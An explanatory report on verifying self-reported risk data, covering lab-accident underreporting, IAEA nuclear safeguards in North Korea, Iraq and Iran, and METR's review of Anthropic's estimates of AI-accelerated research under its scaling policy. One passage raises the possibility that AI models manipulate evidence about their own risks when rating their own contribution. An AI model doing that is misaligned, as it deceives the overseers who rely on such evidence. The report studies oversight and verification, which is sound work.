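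Other evidence also suggests that laboratory accidents are underreported. According to Relias Media, an outside panel found that a significant percentage of CDC staff feared repercussions from reporting incidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories that uncovered many unknown events, and extrapolated to roughly 1,000 possible accidents a year. In Brazil, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (2025) compared workers' answers with official accident records. The workers described 29 accidents and the records held 16, so about 45% were missing, including all five scratches. The Brazilian study comes closest to measuring underreporting directly, but it is small, and its accidents include falls and blows from horses' heads.

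HHS OIG's 2018 review was more reassuring. The CDC had requested it because so many laboratories reported nothing. HHS OIG surveyed 22 registered organisations and got usable answers from 21. Fourteen had reported at least one event since registering. The other seven said they had never had one to report, and HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 was underreporting.

This is weak evidence that reporting was complete. HHS OIG chose the organisations to cover different sizes and types, so they aren't statistically representative, and it didn't verify their answers. Its only check on the seven was that CDC inspectors hadn't cited them for failing to report between 2013 and 2015. An organisation that had successfully hidden an accident would have passed this check. It would also have had little reason to admit the accident in the survey, because the office asking the questions can impose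 fines. Even so, eight of the 21 organisations mentioned fear of negative consequences as a possible obstacle to reporting.

The review contains a good innocent explanation for some of the lack of reports, which is that the organisations that had never reported were smaller. These seven averaged three laboratories each, and the others averaged nine. The 21 organisations had about 147 laboratories in total, and ten of them filed about 40 reports from 2013 to 2015. At that rate, an organisation with three laboratories would average 0.8 reports in three years. If accidents occur independently, it would have a 44% chance of filing none, even if it reported every accident. Size is a less convincing explanation for why the seven had never reported, because they had been registered for about 12 years on average, though reports were rarer everywhere in the early years.

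Together, the studies make it likely that many minor accidents and near misses go unreported. They provide much less evidence about serious exposures to select agents, which a worker who wants treatment has a strong reason to report.

Canadian laboratories must keep an internal record of every incident, and government inspectors compare it with the reports the laboratory has sent in, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. This check could narrow the uncertainty because it catches institutions that fail to report accidents they know about, as Texas A&M did. It misses accidents that workers never mentioned to anyone, and the scale of underreporting is still impossible to estimate, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. Regular blood tests could reveal some of those accidents by detecting antibodies,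 whether or not the worker is willing to report. However, they work only for pathogens that leave a detectable trace, and a positive result may come from an exposure outside the laboratory.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Many biosafety specialists want to copy a system from aviation that lets people admit mistakes without being punished. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American pilots, but the space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report errors and near misses to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

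The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish the people who send them. If it learns of a violation another way, it will usually waive the penalty for a person who filed a report within ten days. It won't waive the penalty if the violation was deliberate, if the case involves a crime or an accident, or if the person has committed another violation in the past five years.

GAO studied this system in 2010 along with others in nuclear power and veterans' hospitals. It concluded that a national system for biological laboratories should be voluntary, open to all workers, and cover hazards and near misses as well as accidents. Workers should be able to describe events in their own words, with strong guarantees of confidentiality. A central body would have to analyse the reports and pass on the lessons, since people stop reporting if they see no result. GAO also suggested limited immunity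 for laboratories that report under the existing mandatory rules. USDA agreed with GAO's recommendations for those rules, but HHS rejected two of the three and accepted the other only in part.

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) called for a national database of laboratory accidents, modelled on aviation's, and noted that many institutions were reluctant to share their data. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) found that nobody had created such a system for select agents. *Trust, but Verify* (2025) again proposed a national system, with protections for both individuals and institutions.

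Immunity for reporting accidents might work less well in laboratories than in aviation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so a promise to waive the penalty has value. In the terms used earlier, the waiver is worth p × F, the chance of detection times the penalty. A researcher who was alone when a tube broke faces a p close to zero and gains almost nothing from immunity. Checks that raise p would therefore make the reporting system more effective, though its supporters sometimes present the two as alternatives.

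Confidential reports also can't be used to trigger stricter rules. Once NASA has removed the identifying details, nobody can count one airline's reports and regulate it accordingly. The number of voluntary reports also reflects trust in the system more than safety. A regulator that wants obligations to start after a certain number of accidents still needs to count them through mandatory reports, but it can use confidential reports to learn what kinds of accident that count misses.

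### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States still has no single accident reporting system for all biological laboratories. The select agent rules remain in force, but their scope changed in January 2025, when the government removed the three listed species of *Brucella*. These species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications that laboratories reported to the CDC in 2024. The infection at Texas A&M would no longer fall under the programme. The change may well reduce the number of reported releases even if no laboratory becomes safer, so comparisons between 2024 and later years will need to correct for it.

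In July 2026 the government shut down what it considers dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The largest proposed change to reporting came a month later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents a draft policy to replace its guidelines, which date back almost 50 years. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the existing guidelines apply until it adopts a final policy. The table uses the four standard biosafety levels, with level 4 having the strictest containment.

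| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Laboratory research with biohazards, including natural human pathogens, modified organisms, toxins and prions |
| Institutions covered | Those that NIH supports | Those that NIH supports |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Immediate report of any definite or potential exposure | Report of any incident, including potential exposures |
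| Level 2 | Immediate report of definite exposures | Report of some incidents that require treatment specific to the pathogen |
| Other events | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses, within 30 days | Confirmed or potential infections, and releases that could endanger the community |

The draft would bring many natural pathogens under a reporting duty for the first time, including the bacterium that killed the two microbiologists in 2000. It would also require incident reports to use a template, which should make them easier to compare. But the duty would remain a condition of NIH funding, so it would still not cover a private laboratory that takes no NIH money and works with unlisted pathogens.

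## Nuclear material declared by states and checked by inspectors

Nuclear material is easier to check than a laboratory accident, which may leave no trace. Inspectors can weigh the material, take samples and seal the containers. The international control system still starts from states' own reports, but its rules account for the possibility that some are false.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs this system. It is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog and the model for some proposed AI agencies. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must also accept "safeguards", which are IAEA checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The inspectors work for the IAEA, not the state they inspect, but a state can object to particular inspectors and can physically keep all of them out.

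### The state's accounts and the inspectors' checks

A state sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and the design of each facility. Plant operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves, and the state reports the changes. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count items, test the measuring equipment and send samples to laboratories. They also seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. If the seals and recordings are intact, the inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

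The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might cheat. The state could overstate shipments, understate production, replace missing fuel with dummies, or tamper with a camera. It could also borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

The central calculation is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 450 kg and has 147 kg at the end, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or one of the four measurements may be wrong.

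A shortfall becomes serious at about one "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of this much separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month.

### Why a large plant can lose 8 kilograms unnoticed

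Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from it. Bourgeois (2000), in *Engineering specificity*, estimates that a plant handling 800 tonnes of fuel a year processes about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A significant quantity, 8 kg, is 0.1% of that. If the measurements have an uncertainty of 1%, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used:

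E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two stocktakings. To keep false alarms at 5%, the inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg in this example. To be detected 95% of the time, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 263 kg in total. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

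If someone took 8 kg from the plant in the example, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Monthly stocktaking would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kg at the same 1% uncertainty, but the operator would have to clear out the process equipment every time. To detect a loss of 8 kg with yearly stocktaking, the uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.03%.

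Inspectors who use the same instruments as the state still have the same measurement error, even though they are independent. Seals and cameras help because they don't depend on weighing. A recording can show that a container wasn't removed, which is useful even if nobody knows its contents to the nearest kilogram.

Shortfalls have taken years to explain. By 1994, a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel at Tokaimura could not account for about 69 kg. Much of it was probably powder stuck to the equipment, but the instrument for measuring this residue had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the sealed cabinets and recover the powder. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it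 had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed the loss for eight months. The accounting staff found the first sign of it, before any safety alarm went off. Lyman argues that the IAEA has been too reluctant to treat unexplained shortfalls as violations, and would accept more false alarms in return for better detection. But a regulator that raises a false alarm accuses a government of something close to building a bomb, and if it did so often, it might lose the cooperation it needs to find the cause of a shortfall.

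### North Korea's plutonium

Chemical analysis can expose a false declaration even when the quantities are tiny. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The country then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams of it and the waste from the process.

The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Some of the plutonium also decays into the element americium at a known rate, which helps to date the separation. Plutonium and waste from a single operation should therefore match each other and the reactor's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies first appeared in July 1992. The samples of plutonium and waste did not match, and neither fitted the declared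 history of the fuel. This suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium that would match the waste, as well as waste it had not shown that would match the plutonium. But the IAEA could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to, in its words, "grams or kilograms".

IAEA inspectors needed to sample two sites in North Korea that they believed held nuclear waste. They had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt from inspection, and offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets without weakening the inspection.

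On 9 February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea. Its agreements allow such inspections when the information a state provides is inadequate. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, but inspectors continued to lose evidence of how much plutonium it had produced. In May 1994 it was unloading fuel from its reactor in a way that would soon make the amount impossible to verify, IAEA head Hans Blix warned in a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994). Ten years after North Korea's original declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it. North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon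 in 2006.

The inspectors' measurements showed that the declaration was wrong, but could not establish the true figure without access, even with better laboratory work.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

In Iraq, the declared material gave no comparable warning. Iraq had also joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared material where it should have been.

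After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights to search the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235) for weapons. Iraq had never declared one of the main plants, at Tarmiya. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

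Checking a declaration is a different task from searching for what it leaves out. Suppose a state declares 100 containers and has filled five of them with dummy material. Inspectors have a 68% chance of finding at least one dummy if they open 20 containers at random, and a 95% chance if they open 45. But if the state keeps its secret material in a building that is not on the list, inspectors could open all 100 containers and find nothing wrong. They cannot calculate their chance of finding such a building in the same way, because there is no complete list of places to sample.

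### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's agreements covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but the agency had concentrated on the material that states declared. In 1993 it began a programme to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of the programme's measures under its existing powers, but others needed the states' consent. Those led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign.

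A state that applies the protocol must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and imports of raw uranium, which the older agreements largely left out. This makes a secret programme harder to supply, because inspectors can compare what a mine produces with what the declared plants use. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the routine inspections, normally at 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces there and have a laboratory check the samples for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain after cleaning.

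The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only where the state has both agreements in force. Inspectors base this conclusion on finding no sign of secret work, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol's powers could not guarantee the discovery of all undeclared activities. The other weakness is that states have less reason to sign the more they have to hide.

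### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It had been applying the protocol voluntarily but stopped in February 2021. By then inspectors were investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not cooperated with that investigation. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing later that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

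Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, then agreed on new inspection procedures in September. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on the country. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power station during the reporting period. The IAEA estimated that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the roughly 90% typical of weapons. The agency could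 no longer give any information on the stockpile's size, composition or location.

Satellite images were a partial substitute. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The new enrichment plant was even harder to monitor. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

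In *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Liechtenstein (2026) reports that Iran promised to resume its obligations when conditions permit, but would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also wanted assurances that information given to the IAEA would stay confidential. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

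### What a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of hidden material only to the extent that a state with something to hide is more likely to refuse than one without. In terms of odds:

odds after refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if hiding ÷ chance of refusal if not hiding)

A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of hidden material when honest states also have reason to refuse. To use invented figures, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding material. If 90% of states with hidden material would refuse a visit and 10% of the others would, a refusal raises the probability to 50%. But if another country has just bombed the state, even an honest government may refuse for fear of revealing targets. If 95% of states with hidden material and 60% of the others would refuse in that situation, a refusal raises the probability to only 15%.

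North Korea's refusal was strong evidence because samples had already contradicted its account and the inspectors had asked for two specific places. Iran's explanation is more convincing, at least for the bombed sites. It is weaker for the facilities that the 2025 strikes left undamaged, since Iran had readmitted inspectors to many of them that autumn. The IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran rather than at the site. Bombing can't explain why Iran stopped applying the protocol four years earlier, although the United States had already abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal under which Iran had resumed applying it.

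Under the safeguards agreements, the IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone missing. This puts the burden of proof on the state, and the Board doesn't have to determine the state's motives.

The response to such a finding is much less certain. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council within two months of demanding the special inspection. It waited almost 15 months to report Iran after finding it in non-compliance, and the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists repeated deferrals, each meant to give Iran time to cooperate. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China,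 which voted against the resolution, can veto such action.

There is no automatic substitute figure for missing uranium, as there is for an American power plant's missing emissions data. Delay also makes the eventual check harder. Inspectors who return to Iran will have to reconstruct more than a year of uranium movements without continuous records. For the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the gap in records goes back to February 2021.

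## AI companies measuring how much AI speeds up their own research

Research progress has no agreed unit, whereas inspectors who can't enter an Iranian enrichment plant still know they would measure its uranium in kilograms. An AI developer can count the code its engineers ship, ask its staff how much faster they work, or track how quickly its models' test scores rise. At Anthropic, these methods have given increases of about 8, 12 and 2 times, respectively.

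Anthropic uses the pace of progress as the indicator for a threshold in its safety policy. It has also let an outside evaluator read much of its private evidence, so others can partly compare what the company published with what it knew.

### What counts as crossing

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes two situations in which Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as crossed. One is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

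The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This applies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power (compute), must plausibly have caused much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

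Doubling the rate of progress requires squaring the yearly gain in "effective" compute. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses three times as much compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go three times as far, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the developer makes two normal years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

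Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but did not take part in its work on this question. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers don't speed up discovery in proportion. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally,

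speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers who work twice as fast then make algorithmic progress only 1.41 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, that raises the yearly gain from 9-fold to about 14-fold. To reach 81-fold, they would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find.

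### Anthropic judges its own case

The company's experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if it judges that the report covers a model past the research threshold and that the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess whether the conclusions are right. If Anthropic concludes that a model is just below the threshold, this rule doesn't require a review, however much the company has redacted. The EPA had a similar problem when it relied on Volkswagen to disclose its own defeat device.

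Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic says the change protects highly sensitive information as the company grows.

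Anthropic's motive to stay below the threshold depends on its competitors, because crossing it restricts Anthropic much less in a race with less careful companies. The policy's strictest safety measures for this threshold are recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. But if Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them.

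A company that sells AI also has a commercial motive to report high figures, so that it can tell customers and investors that its models are transforming its own research.

### Three wordings in less than five months

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, kept the old wording of two years' progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress, which by the calculation above is much harder to double than productivity.

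Version 3.4 also clarified whether AI tools can cross the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and concedes that this has been hard to define in a measurable way.

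Both of Anthropic's published explanations are reasonable, but each time the company settled an ambiguity, it chose the reading that was harder to meet. The second change took effect a week before 15 July, and METR's review of the company's next risk report assessed models as of that date. If a regulator had attached legal duties to the February wording, it would have had to decide which meaning applied while the value was close to the threshold.

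The current policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter obligations. The entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic dropped in February was one of these.

### A survey of sixteen employees

On 10 February, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had not crossed that lower threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

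Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first assessment under the new policy, rated the risk from automated research "very low". Its summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research, but the more detailed section made only the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own were saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to show what they couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

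The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the survey would have given the reassuring result.

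Five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk. Asking people whether they understood a question can make sense, but this approach would have missed any of the other 11 who had misunderstood it in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

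METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate wording was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

The survey's framing may have pushed answers in the same direction. Employees could read in its title and opening that the company would use it to decide whether to apply a higher safety level. The table with the central question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no without prompting, up to about 17% of the staff might have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

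Better questions wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In a later account of its own survey on AI use, METR (2026) describes surveys as a cheap complement to other evidence, but one that is flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Its earlier trials with software developers had made METR doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

METR's other main objection was that the survey measured whether a model could replace researchers, when progress could be dramatically faster without that. AI might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while humans still chose the research direction. Evidence against full automation therefore couldn't rule out the acceleration that the new policy treats as a separate way to cross the threshold.

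### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a whole field of research.

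Much of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. A company that has to decide before release can't use such evidence, and when only a company's staff can use a model, outsiders can learn nothing about it from the absence of public reports.

METR began the official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could veto publication or redact sensitive information, though METR could say if Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto.

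Under these terms, the review is an audit but not an independent measurement, because Anthropic chose the reviewer and could have overruled it. The audit still had an effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question, and wrote an updated review on that basis.

### An estimate just below two

By August 2026 Anthropic was estimating acceleration directly. Its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

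METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that is a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with a threshold of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may have accurately reported the central estimate, but it didn't show how uncertain it was that the true value was below 2. To use invented figures, an estimate of 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3 leaves a 43% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic would have assigned a lower probability, since it suspected that its estimate was too high. Readers of the public version couldn't have known that the company thought it plausible that it had already passed a factor of 2.

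METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The review was published on 5 November, when the models were almost four months old.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure can't be converted into a rate of progress. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everyone else worked at the old speed, the whole job would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

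Anthropic based this estimate partly on ratings from its own models, the same systems whose contribution it was measuring. The company's policy warns about this kind of evidence, recommending that developers past the research threshold consider whether AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own risks.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's fullest check was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the process, in which the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it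 free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic no longer had a veto over publication, but it could decline individual requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat the company's tests. Its review was like checking the auditors' notebooks and interviewing the plant's staff in Gujarat without taking new samples.

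The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared two rates:

acceleration = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include or how to combine the tests. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold of 2 could therefore choose a defensible method that gave a result below 2.

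The estimate of acceleration depends on the earlier period as much as the recent one. In an invented example, the index now rises by 23 points a year, up from 12, so the acceleration is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate is 16, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have had such a slow period before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of 1.4, but it thought the gap between this and the Anthropic-only figure might instead mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

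According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models was about 1.7, and data on recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR could date these models because it learned when most employees had got access to each.

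Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It is unknown how far this speedup carries over to open-ended work.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. But the company's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

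The table shows how much the estimated speedup depends on the indicator. The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the staff figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

| Indicator | Value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times | Anthropic |
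| Staff's estimate of their own speed with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic employees |
| Share of research work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using its models' ratings |
| Pace of progress, private August report | Just below 2 times | Anthropic |
| Pace of progress, main index analysis | 1.9 times | METR |
| Pace of progress, other index analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR |
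| Pace of progress, models from all developers | 1.4 times | METR |

The 12-fold and 2-fold figures don't necessarily conflict. In Cotra's rough model, overall progress doubles when researchers work about ten times as fast, which is close to what the staff reported. This agreement only weakly supports either number, since the model is simple and the poll is informal.

### What readers could not check

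Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic also withdrew one check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR publicly disclosed the withdrawal.

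METR's independence has limits too. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR states on its website that it has received access and free model use from several large developers. It also told readers that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a company's goodwill.

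The acceleration assessment was done without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). After the assessment, in mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers would have employee-level access for safety reviews.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed

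In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's findings and concluded that the company had probably already crossed that threshold.

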